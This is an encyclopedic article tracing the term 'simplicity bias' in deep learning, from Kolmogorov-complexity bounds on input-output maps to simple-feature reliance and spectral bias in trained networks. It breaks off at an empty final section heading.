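# "Simplicity bias" in deep learning: the history of the term and its several senses

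## Background: why networks need a bias, and where the phrase came from

"Simplicity bias" refers to the tendency of neural networks to arrive at simple solutions when complicated ones would fit their training data equally well. Researchers offer it as part of the answer to the long-standing puzzle of why networks with millions of adjustable numbers predict well on data they have never seen. They disagree about whether the simple thing is the function a network computes, a feature of the data or the procedure that runs inside the network. They also measure simplicity differently and disagree about whether the preference comes from the architecture (the layout of the network), the training method or the data.

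### Weights, functions and ties

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each setting of the weights defines a function, which takes an input and returns an output. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) illustrate the learning problem in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* with a buyer who wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour (0 for dark green, 1 for dark brown) and softness (0 for rock hard, 1 for mushy).

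A small network for this job has three weights, w₁, w₂ and b, and outputs "good" whenever w₁ × colour + w₂ × softness + b is above zero. Suppose the buyer has tried two mangoes. The one with colour 0.2 and softness 0.2 was bad, and the one with colour 0.7 and softness 0.8 was good. The weights (1, 1, −1) classify both correctly, and so do the weights (0, 1, −0.4), which ignore colour. But for a brown, firm mango with colour 0.9 and softness 0.2, the first set of weights gives "good" and the second gives "bad", and the two tastings don't show which is right. Different weights can also compute the same function, as (2, 2, −2) and (1, 1, −1) do.

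This toy network is already overparameterized, meaning it has more adjustable weights (three) than training examples (two), and many different solutions fit. The standard way to find one is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It starts from random weights, then repeatedly takes a few examples, works out which way to move each weight to reduce the error on them, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it end at one fitting solution rather than another. Without one, the method could not make a prediction for the third mango. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the term only for breaking ties among solutions that already fit, and distinguish it from regularization, which accepts a somewhat worse fit to the training data in return for lower complexity.

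### Networks that can memorize anything

Classical learning theory dealt with the problem by limiting the class of functions a method can choose from. If that class has low capacity, meaning little ability to fit arbitrary labels, then error on the training data is provably, with high probability, a good estimate of error on new data.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, checked whether this could account for deep networks. They randomly labeled the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, so that the labels had no relationship to the images. A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 weights, still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On the test images it got 9.78%, about what guessing would achieve. With the true labels and the same settings, the network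 again reached 100% in training but got 85.75% on the test images. A larger network fitted 95.20% of a million random labels on ImageNet, drawn from 1,000 categories. The team did not retune anything for the random labels, and training took only modestly longer.

SGD can find functions that memorize pure noise, so networks cannot generalize simply because they have few functions to choose from. The usual regularizers help but don't explain it either. Adding random cropping and a penalty on large weights raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the training method was responsible. They showed that, for linear models, SGD converges to a solution that fits the data and has a small norm (roughly, small weights overall), even though the training objective doesn't require a small norm. They did not extend the proof to deep networks.

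*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the puzzle back to work from 1996 and credits the later random-label experiment with sharpening it. Sterkenburg and colleagues sharpen it further with a short argument. Suppose the labels are noisy, so that even the best possible rule errs with probability q. A network that fits every training label has a training error of zero and an error of at least q on new data. The gap between the two is therefore at least q, however much data there is, so a theory that works by guaranteeing small gaps cannot help here.

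### An old preference and an old quarrel

Machine learning already had a rule, known as Occam's razor, for choosing between hypotheses that fit the data equally well, which is to choose the simpler one. Few object to this rule as a way to get models that people can understand, but researchers disagree about whether simpler models are also more accurate.

Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, tested the claim directly on decision trees, classifiers that work through a series of yes-or-no questions. They took a rule over five yes-or-no features and built every tree that fitted 20 of the 32 possible cases. Over 100 trials, trees with five questions were on average more accurate than trees with four, and trees with seven more accurate than trees with six. This is because a correct tree for that rule needs at least eight questions, so any smaller tree misclassifies some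 cases. When the rule depended on a single feature, the smallest trees did best. Even with the harder rule, when two fitting trees were picked at random, the smaller one was more often the more accurate.

Webb, in *occams razor in machine learning*, calls the belief that less complex classifiers make fewer errors "misguided", and presents software that makes finished decision trees more complex while lowering their error. Esmeir and Markovitch, in *Occam’s Razor Just Got Sharper*, sample trees that fit the data for many real-world problems and conclude in favour of the razor, at least for decision trees.

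The classical theorems concern the capacity of a whole class of functions, whereas recent explanations of deep learning appeal to the simplicity of the one function that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that neither property implies the other. A low-capacity class may consist entirely of complicated functions, while the family of sine curves sin(αx), each specified by a single parameter α, has infinite capacity. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to good generalization, so showing that networks favour simple functions does not by itself show that this is why they succeed. The closest results are bounds based on compressing the trained network, but these are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under a scheme fixed in advance, which is already an assumption about the problem.

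### Simple patterns first

A year after the random-label experiment, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* whether networks treat real data the way they treat noise. They trained a network 100 times from different random starting weights, each time for a single pass through the data. With real images, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run, or incorrectly in nearly every run. With noise in place of the images, all examples were about equally hard. We would expect this if the real images share patterns that the network learns early.

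They tracked complexity during training with a measure they call the critical sample ratio. This is the share of data points for which a change to the input, too small for a person to notice, can change the network's prediction. If many points lie that close to a border between classes, the borders must be dense, and the function counts as complex. The ratio rose during training and was higher for networks trained on noise. The most telling runs mixed real labels with random ones, with 20% to 80% of the labels random. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell while the ratio climbed steeply. By then the network had learned the general patterns and was memorizing the rest.

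Arpit and colleagues write of "simple patterns" but do not use the phrase "simplicity bias". Their result concerns the order in which a network learns things, not which of several perfect fits it ends up with, since in these experiments the network went on to fit the noise as well. They attribute the result partly to the data, as well as to the architecture and the training procedure.

### The phrase before and after 2018

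The words were already in use elsewhere. Little and Shiffrin (2009), in *Simplicity Bias in the Estimation of Causal Functions*, showed five psychology graduate students scatterplots of noisy points and asked them to mark the underlying curve in each. All five leaned towards low-degree polynomials, three mostly towards sloping straight lines and two towards flat ones. In machine learning, Murphy and Pazzani had written of a "bias towards simplicity" in 1994. Zenil, Badillo and colleagues (2017) came closer to the later meaning in *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution*, which studied the outputs of computing models weaker than a full computer. The current version of the paper, first posted in November 2017, contains the expression "simplicity/complexity bias".

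The usage that reached deep learning began in February 2018 with Dingle, Camargo and Louis's *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. They found that many systems, when given random inputs, are likely to produce simple outputs. The paper was not about learning.

Louis, a physicist at Oxford, explains the idea with monkeys at a keyboard in *‘Simplicity bias’ in science*. On a typewriter with N keys, a monkey produces any particular text of 1,000 characters with probability 1/N¹⁰⁰⁰, whether the text is orderly or jumbled. Suppose the monkey instead types into a computer that runs whatever it receives. The 22 characters of *Print "0011" 250 times* produce a 1,000-character string, and the monkey types them with probability 1/N²², which is far higher than 1/N¹⁰⁰⁰. For most strings, the shortest program is little more than "print" followed by the string itself.

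The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The choice of programming language shifts K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that a universal computer fed with random programs outputs x with probability 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. The theorem is hard to use in practice because no general method can compute K, and most systems of interest to scientists are not universal computers.

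Dingle and colleagues derived a weaker version that does without universality. Take a map f with a finite set of n inputs. A program that knows f and n can run every input through the map and tabulate how often each output appears. A standard coding scheme then gives each output x a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, so that frequent outputs get short ones. Since this codeword is enough to recover x, the complexity of x, given the map, cannot be much more than −log₂ P(x). Turned around, an output that is hard to describe must be rare. If the map itself is simple, knowing it hardly shortens the description of x, and the map drops out of the formula. What remains is the bound

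P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

P(x) is the probability that a random input gives the output x, and K̃(x) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of x. The estimate comes from counting the distinct patterns in a string, a method from the Lempel–Ziv family of file compressors. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. The constant a is positive and sets how steeply the upper bound falls as complexity grows. One can predict it by dividing log₂ of the number of outputs by the largest complexity among them. The constant b shifts the whole bound up or down, and its default value is zero.

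The map has to meet five conditions:

- Its own description must be short compared with that of a typical output.
- It must have many more inputs than outputs.
- It must have a large number of outputs, since the effect blurs in small systems.
- It must be nonlinear.
- It must be "well behaved", which excludes maps that mostly produce things like the digits of π. A short program generates those digits, but a compressor finds no pattern in them and overrates their complexity.

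RNA folding was the main example. The input is a sequence of 55 letters, each one of four, and the output is the set of bonds that forms when the strand folds. There are about 1.3 × 10³³ sequences and 10¹³ structures, but fewer than 0.1% of the structures account for half of all sequences. With a = 0.32, ten extra units of estimated complexity lower the ceiling on a structure's probability by a factor of about nine, and this ceiling matched the computed probabilities well. The same pattern appeared in a model of the body's daily clock, a financial trading model and a scheme for drawing plant shapes.

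One of their examples showed no simplicity bias. They multiplied a string of bits by a fixed 32 × 32 table of random entries, each +1 or −1, and turned each result into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign, a step they compare to the thresholds in simple neural networks. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler than the rest. A table of independent random entries takes a long description, so the map violates the condition on its own complexity. When they instead generated the table from one simple row, simple outputs were more likely. A lopsided distribution is therefore not enough to establish simplicity bias, though *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) treats strong lopsidedness as a prerequisite for it.

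The 2018 result also gives only an upper bound on an output's probability. Levin's theorem gives a lower bound as well, so for a universal computer every simple output is likely. Under the 2018 bound, a simple output may still be rare, and many are. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) even counts an abundance of simple but improbable outputs as a signature of simplicity bias. The bound also doesn't guarantee that most observed outputs are simple, because complex outputs may be so much more numerous that their combined probability is greater.

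In this original sense, simplicity bias is a property of a map whose inputs are sampled at random, and it involves no training data or learner. Applying the idea to deep learning requires treating a network's weights as the input and the function they compute as the output.

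## Simple functions: what random weights tend to compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) took that step in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, a few months after the paper on input–output maps. Their parameter-function map assigns to each setting θ of a network's weights the function f_θ that the network computes. Drawing the weights at random therefore gives a distribution over functions, where P(f) is the probability of drawing weights that compute f.

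The general bound should apply to networks with many inputs, because the map from a network's weights to the function it computes has a short description compared with a typical function. The description only has to specify the architecture and say to evaluate the network on every input. It doesn't include the random weights, which are the input to the map. In the example where Dingle and colleagues found no simplicity bias, the table of random numbers was part of the map itself. For small networks the theory gives a weaker guarantee, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

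### A hundred million random networks

The main experiment used a network small enough to count its possible functions, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits by listing the network's outputs in order. A network that copies its first input, for example, gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. There are 2¹²⁸ possible strings, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the team checked that the network could express almost all of them.

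They drew the weights at random 10⁸ times and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up many times, though a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. All of the frequent functions were simple. A function's probability fell steeply as its complexity rose, as the bound predicts.

The complexity measure was again the Lempel–Ziv count of distinct patterns, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards and multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7. The result depends slightly on the order of the inputs, so Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and how often its output changes when one input flips. These gave similar results, though some functions were simple by one measure but not by another. Changing the distribution of the random weights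 made very little difference.

When the team ranked the functions from most to least common, the r-th had a probability of about 1/(89r). By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Most of that range is extrapolated, because even the team's largest sample, 10¹⁰ draws, was too small to measure probabilities far below 10⁻¹⁰.

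*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that for a perceptron, which has no hidden layer, with random weights and no constant term b, every possible number of 1s in the output string is equally likely. With seven inputs, the string of all 0s has a probability of 1/128, and all the strings with exactly 64 ones together have the same probability, although there are vastly more of them. The paper also proves that in infinitely wide networks, this bias towards lopsided strings grows with the number of ReLU layers (layers whose units output zero for any negative input). However, lopsidedness is a weak measure of simplicity, since a balanced string such as 101010… can also be very simple.

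Valle Pérez and colleagues then trained the small network on part of the 128 inputs and compared it with an "unbiased learner", which picks at random among all the functions that fit the training examples. The unbiased learner does no better than chance on inputs it has not seen. The network did much better than the unbiased learner when the target function was simple, but its advantage shrank as the target became more complex. Its error on random targets was at least as high as the unbiased learner's. Ordinary SGD often failed to fit the training examples, so the team used a variant that concentrates on the examples the network is getting wrong.

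The final version of the paper, for the 2019 ICLR conference, also links the bias to a guarantee about error on new data. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights fit all m training labels. If one picks at random among the weight settings that fit, the expected error ε satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

The guarantee is strong when the true labels are ones that random weights often produce. With 10,000 training images sorted into two classes, a convolutional network (a type designed for images) had an error of 2.3% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the bound was 13.4%. On CIFAR-10 the error was 32.0%, and the bound was 48.5%, barely better than guessing. The theorem covers weights picked at random rather than found by training, so to apply it to trained networks the team had to assume that SGD samples the well-fitting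 weights "close to uniformly".

### One function's probability and the total

Random weights can still usually give a complex function even if each simple function is more probable than each complex one. Suppose a network can compute 10 simple functions, each with probability 0.02, and 8,000 complex ones, each with probability 0.0001. Each simple function is 200 times as likely as each complex one. But the simple functions have a total probability of 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 and the complex ones 8,000 × 0.0001 = 0.8, so four in five random draws of the weights give a complex function. Dingle and colleagues had warned of this for maps in general.

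In the small network too, if the 1/(89r) rule holds at every rank, the hundred million most common functions account for only about 21% of draws. Nearly all the other draws give functions too rare to turn up twice in a sample of 10⁸. The plot of probability against complexity omits functions that came up only once, because a function's probability can't be estimated well from a single appearance.

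Whether random weights tend to compute simple functions depends on how fast the number of functions grows with complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, point out that the number of strings with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ. If the probability of each function falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. With a slightly weaker bias, complex functions are more likely in total. If each function's probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), a function with K = 120 is 2⁹⁰ times less likely than one with K = 20, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions with K = 120, so their total probability is about a thousand times higher.

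Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured the total probability of all functions at each level of complexity for a network with seven inputs and ten layers. At an ordinary scale of weights, these totals were nearly flat, so a random network of this kind is about as likely to land on one level of complexity as on another. That is still a strong preference for simplicity compared with picking a function uniformly from all 2¹²⁸, which almost always gives one close to the maximum complexity, but it doesn't mean that random networks are usually simple. The 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, called the bias only "strong enough" to counteract the growth in the number of functions with complexity. The published abstract describes the cancellation as exact, which a nearly flat curve can't show.

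### Does training follow the random draw?

Networks are trained with SGD rather than by drawing random weights until some fit the training data, so a bias in random weights bears on trained networks only if SGD finds roughly the same functions as random drawing would.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares two probabilities for each function f, given a training set S. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that training from random starting weights ends at f. P_B(f|S) is the probability of getting f by drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit S. The B stands for Bayesian, because this amounts to starting from P(f), removing every function that contradicts the data, and keeping the ratios between the remaining probabilities the same.

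In the main experiment, the team trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to distinguish even from odd digits on 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each function by the labels it assigns to 100 test images, so 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions fit the training set. They trained the network a million times and counted the functions it reached. To estimate P_B, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights. It can be conditioned on the training data directly, whereas hardly any random draw of weights would fit all 10,000 labels.

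The two methods agreed closely. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both, and each function's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The agreement was much worse when the team randomized 20% of the training labels.

| | True labels | 20% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average test error, random draw | 1.61% | 5.80% |
| Average test error, SGD | 1.88% | 13.4% |
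| Share of random-draw probability on functions both methods found | 99.96% | 99.3% |
| Share of SGD probability on functions both methods found | 97.70% | 24.3% |

The runs with random labels used 50 test images. With noisy labels, trained networks still found the functions that the random draw favours, but three quarters of the time they reached other functions. Mingard and colleagues suggest that SGD is more likely to find a function that occupies an enormously larger region of weight space. This explanation holds only when the differences in size are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects training, and noisy labels make those differences smaller.

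With clean labels, the match held for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, for several architectures and for four variants of SGD. The training settings still affected the error. On MNIST, raising the number of examples per step from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67% with the same network and SGD variant. Mingard and colleagues call such effects "second order" and distinguish them from the question of why networks generalize at all. These effects may matter most to someone who wants to know which of two good solutions a network will reach.

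Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, object that the assumptions behind the infinitely wide stand-in do not directly apply to practical networks of finite width. Drawing random weights until some fit the training data avoids this problem, but it is feasible only for tiny training sets. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, did this for two-class problems with at most 32 training examples, and the networks they drew did worse on new data than those trained with SGD. Making the networks wider improved the trained ones but left the random ones mostly unchanged, which is good evidence that SGD adds a bias of its own. Both kinds got worse by about the same amount when made deeper, which suggests that this effect comes from the architecture.

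Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method, from statistical physics, is a random walk that steers away from combinations it has already visited often, so that it also reaches rare ones. SGD's advantage over the random draw generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 to 600 images. Similarly, in the 2020 paper, the two probabilities matched more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. This evidence suggests that the random draw approximates SGD fairly well when data are plentiful and clean, but poorly when they are scarce or noisy. However, the experiments with directly drawn weights compared accuracy rather than complexity, so they are only indirect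 evidence about simplicity.

### Turning the bias down

In the 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this evidence. Earlier work showed that networks favour simple functions and that they generalize well, but nobody could vary the preference for simplicity and measure the effect on generalization, so some other property might have been responsible.

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that squeezes each unit's output into the range from −1 to 1. In a deep tanh network, the strength of the simplicity bias depends on σ_w, the standard deviation that sets the scale of the random weights. Above a certain σ_w, the network enters what physicists call the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Two nearly identical inputs can then produce unrelated outputs, and the simplicity bias weakens. ReLU networks have no such regime, and their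 bias hardly changes with σ_w.

The team compared σ_w = 1 with σ_w = 8, training on 64 of the 128 inputs and testing on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly. On simple targets the network with σ_w = 8 made far more test errors, while on very complex targets both did badly. At σ_w = 1 the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the target, and at σ_w = 8 the learned functions were usually more complex than the target. For one target, with 100 training examples and 10,000 runs, one network found no solutions above a complexity of about 70 and the other found none below it.

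The chaotic network was still biased towards simplicity in the sense of the 2018 papers. Its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. But this was too little to offset the 2ᴷ growth in the number of functions as complexity K increases, so most of the total probability was on complex functions, and SGD did not correct for this. A network can therefore strongly favour individual simple functions over individual complex ones and still overfit.

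The team's second test is evidence that the poor results did not come from SGD having a harder time, even though changing σ_w also changes where training starts. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is about 1 in 850 when ε is 10% and m is 64. For each level of complexity, the team calculated this factor from only the few most accurate functions and multiplied it by the total probability that random weights give to that level. The calculation involves no training, yet it reproduced the main differences in complexity between the functions that the two trained networks learned.

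### Why the data have to be simple too

A preference for simple functions helps only if the target is simple. By the no-free-lunch theorems, the two networks and the unbiased learner would all do equally badly on average over every possible target. The network's failure on random targets is an example of this.

Real data do seem simple in some respects. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but Mingard and colleagues cite an estimate that the images vary in only about 15 independent ways. It is harder to establish whether such data are simple in the sense that networks favour, because the measures differ and nobody can compute the true Kolmogorov complexity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues against reading the 2025 result as a vindication of Occam's razor, on the grounds that any method of prediction corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths and so has a simplicity bias by some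 standard. On this view, finding such a bias in networks does not justify it, and researchers need to study which assumptions about the world it contains. I think this does limit the philosophical claim, but the experiments still show that one specific measure, chosen before training, predicts which targets a small network will learn well.

### Beyond seven inputs

In the seven-input problem, one can list all 128 inputs, write each function down in full and compress it, but this isn't possible with photographs. For larger networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues looked only at the labels a network gives to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and replaced compression with the critical sample ratio, the share of images close to a border between classes. Labelings with a low ratio were again more likely. Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that a larger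 σ_w, or more layers in the chaotic regime, raised the error on new images. As with the small network, the increase was smaller when they corrupted the labels. These systems were too big for them to repeat the seven-input calculation, so they argue from the similarity of the patterns.

All of these tasks are classification, where the output is one of a few labels. The experiments do not cover networks that predict continuous quantities or language models that produce long texts. The parameter-function map also treats two networks as identical if they give the same outputs, even if they compute those outputs differently. A low complexity score therefore describes only a network's outputs, and the computation that produces them may still be complicated.

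The 2025 paper attributes much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 to biases that the optimizer probably adds to the one already present in random weights. In particular, SGD probably enables feature learning, in which a network's inner layers adapt to patterns in its data. The infinitely wide model used in the 2020 comparison leaves out feature learning.

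## Simple features and low frequencies: what training picks up first

In 2020 the phrase took on a different meaning, about the patterns that training picks out of the data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define simplicity bias as the tendency of standard training procedures such as SGD to find simple models. They cite three papers for the idea. Arpit and colleagues, and Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), wrote about the order in which networks learn patterns. Valle Pérez and colleagues found their bias in the parameter-function map, not in the training procedure.

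### Linear first

Nakkiran and colleagues compared networks during training with linear classifiers like the mango network. They measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier accounts for with the quantity

I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

F is the network's predictions, L is the linear classifier's predictions and Y is the true labels. The first term is the information that the network's predictions give about the labels. The second is the information they still add once the linear classifier's predictions are known.

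Early in training, the linear classifier accounted for almost all of the network's information about the labels. In one task, which divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, it accounted for 80% of that information when the network matched its accuracy. A hypothetical classifier with the same accuracy but randomly placed errors would have accounted for 31%. The network then learned nonlinear patterns, but the part that the linear classifier accounted for did not shrink, even when training continued until the network fitted every example.

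Shallow networks also explained the early progress of an 18-layer network, though the phases were less distinct. The team proposed no general measure of complexity, writing that the correct one "is unclear" and may depend on the data, the architecture and even the starting weights.

### When the complex features never follow

In those experiments the network learned simple patterns first and complex ones later. Shah and colleagues reported that the complex ones may never follow.

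"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" begins with the task of telling white swans from bears. A rule based on colour alone classifies most pictures correctly but fails on polar bears, while one based on shape is almost perfect but more complicated. The paper measures complexity by the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary, where the prediction changes. A feature's complexity is the smallest number of pieces needed to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. If all positive examples have values above zero and all negative ones below, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the line, the boundary needs four.

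Their first synthetic dataset had 50 features. One was linear, the other 49 had five bands each, and any one of the 50 was enough for perfect accuracy. After training, the team scrambled a feature by giving each test example a value drawn at random from the whole dataset, which removed the feature's relationship to the label. The network depends on that feature if accuracy drops to chance, and does not use it if the predictions stay the same.

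Scrambling the linear feature reduced the accuracy of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks to chance, while scrambling all 49 others had no effect. A wider network gave the same result with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. But when the team removed the simple feature, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were not too hard for them to learn.

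The best-known version of the experiment uses images that each join an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, with a zero always paired with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks all used only the digit, although GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when only the vehicles distinguished the classes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the digit counts as the simple half by analogy with the synthetic data rather than by a count of linear pieces. The digit was also the more reliable half, so a network that just used the most predictive feature would have used it too.

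Another synthetic dataset separates the two explanations. The linear feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so using it alone could give at most 95% accuracy. Each other feature had seven bands and allowed 100%. Six networks still relied only on the linear feature and classified about 94% to 95% of the test examples correctly. An extensive search over SGD settings did not help.

The same networks got between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training examples right. The linear feature alone can't account for that accuracy, so the networks had probably memorized many of the exceptions. A simple rule with a long list of exceptions may be a complex function overall, so a preference for simple features does not guarantee a simple function in the sense of the previous section.

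### Why the simple feature wins, and when it stops winning

Shah and colleagues proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and data with one linear and one three-band feature. After training, the weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the three-band feature, where d is the number of inputs. The weights on the three-band feature have hardly changed from their random starting values.

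Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), gives an intuitive explanation of why learning a simple feature first can permanently keep a network from learning another. Examples that the network already classifies well produce almost no change in its weights. If the simple feature handles every example, little error is left to make the network learn another.

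Yunis repeated the joined-image task with a small four-layer network. Exchanging the digits between the two classes gave an error of nearly 100%, while exchanging the vehicles made no difference, as the 2020 result would predict. Yunis then found the three input directions to which each layer responded most strongly and trained a new network that could not use them. Each further round blocked three more directions per layer. Networks from the later rounds did depend on the vehicles, and exchanging them gave errors above 70%.

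Changing the training procedure was enough to reverse the preference, so the architecture alone does not determine which feature a network uses. However, error on ordinary test images also rose over the rounds, and the networks began using the vehicles only after the method had removed most of the signal from the digits. That is close to what happened when Shah and colleagues deleted the simple feature. In larger image networks, the method did little better than training several networks from different random starts.

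The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to sending someone all the training labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a prediction rule p, then spends further bits on correcting its predictions. For N examples the total is

L(p) + N × c(p)

where L(p) is the length of the rule's description and c(p) is the average cost per label. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per label, and a rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits and 0.2 bits per label. With 1,000 examples, colour is cheaper, at 600 bits against 1,200. With 10,000 examples, shape is cheaper, at 3,000 bits against 5,100. The switch comes at 3,000 examples.

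The team tested this by training networks to say whether coloured MNIST digits were smaller or greater than 5. As the training set grew, the networks moved from relying on colour to relying on shape. In a second setup, each image carried one of a set of small watermarks, which predicted the label better than shape did but which the networks had to memorize. With more data, the networks moved from shape to the watermarks, which would make them less reliable wherever the watermarks changed. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks shifted gradually and the theory predicts a sudden jump.

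The weak point is how Marty and colleagues measure L(p). They train networks on data in which only one feature is informative and add up the extra error the networks make before learning it. A "simple" rule is thus one that a network learns from few examples. The experiment shows that when two features are present, how quickly networks learn each one alone predicts which they will use, but it doesn't show that the features are simple by a standard independent of the network.

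According to the theory, no amount of data should make the networks in the 2020 experiments stop using the digit in the joined images, because the digit is both simpler to describe and more accurate. With the noisy linear feature, a network can only guess one label in ten. Correcting for those guesses takes an average of 0.1 bits per label, or 4,000 bits over the roughly 40,000 training examples. Networks should therefore keep to the linear feature only if a seven-band rule takes at least 4,000 more bits to describe. Neither paper reports this difference in description length, so the networks might have switched with a larger training set.

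### Slow waves before fast ones

Another line of work describes what networks learn first in terms of frequency. Any reasonable function can be written as a sum of slow and fast waves, and networks tend to fit the slow ones first. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) named this tendency "spectral bias" in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) call it the *Frequency Principle*, which is also the title of their paper.

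Xu and colleagues give the example of a network learning y = sin(x) + sin(2x). Early in training its output is close to sin(x), and only later does it include the faster wave. At three points the values are:

| x | Slow wave, sin(x) | Fast wave, sin(2x) | Target | Network early in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π/4 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.71 | about 0.71 |
| π/2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| 3π/4 | 0.71 | −1.00 | −0.29 | about 0.71 |

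The early network has the broad hump right and misses the finer variation on both sides of it.

Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 evenly spaced points from a target made of ten waves, with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. The network learned the waves in order from lowest frequency to highest. It did so even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest, so it was not simply fitting the largest waves first.

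They offer two reasons. First, a function needs steep slopes to contain strong high-frequency waves, but the size of a network's weights limits how steep its output can be, and weights grow only gradually during training. Second, for a target with one input, like this one, the maximum rate at which training can correct an error at frequency k is proportional to 1/k, so the maximum at frequency 50 is a tenth of that at frequency 5. Xu and colleagues trace the effect to the activation functions, the fixed curves such as tanh that each unit applies to its input. These curves are smooth enough to contain little high-frequency variation. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends this argument to a wide range of architectures.

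A method that improves its answer step by step does not have to get low frequencies right first. Xu and colleagues solved a standard equation from physics with both a network and the Jacobi method, a classical numerical procedure. Unlike the network, the Jacobi method got the high frequencies right first. Rahaman and colleagues found that the data also matter, since high frequencies become easier to learn when the inputs lie along a complicated curve or surface within the space of possible inputs.

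For images, "frequency" can mean two things. Image frequency is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next, so a blurred photograph has mostly low frequencies. Response frequency is how quickly the network's output changes as the pixel values change. Xu and colleagues state that their principle concerns only response frequency. To test it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they averaged each image's label with those of similar images to get the low-frequency part of the target, and treated the remainder as the high-frequency part. The networks fitted the low-frequency part much sooner.

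The network in the example eventually fits both waves, but the order of learning matters when training stops early. Rahaman and colleagues added a fast wave to the MNIST labels as noise, and error on the clean labels fell to a minimum before the network began to fit the noise. As with the digit and the vehicle, the order can also matter when slow waves alone can fit all the training points, because little error then remains to make the network learn fast ones.

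Lower frequency isn't always better, though. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs found in *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021) that changes which improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies only near the examples of each class.

### Low frequencies before any training

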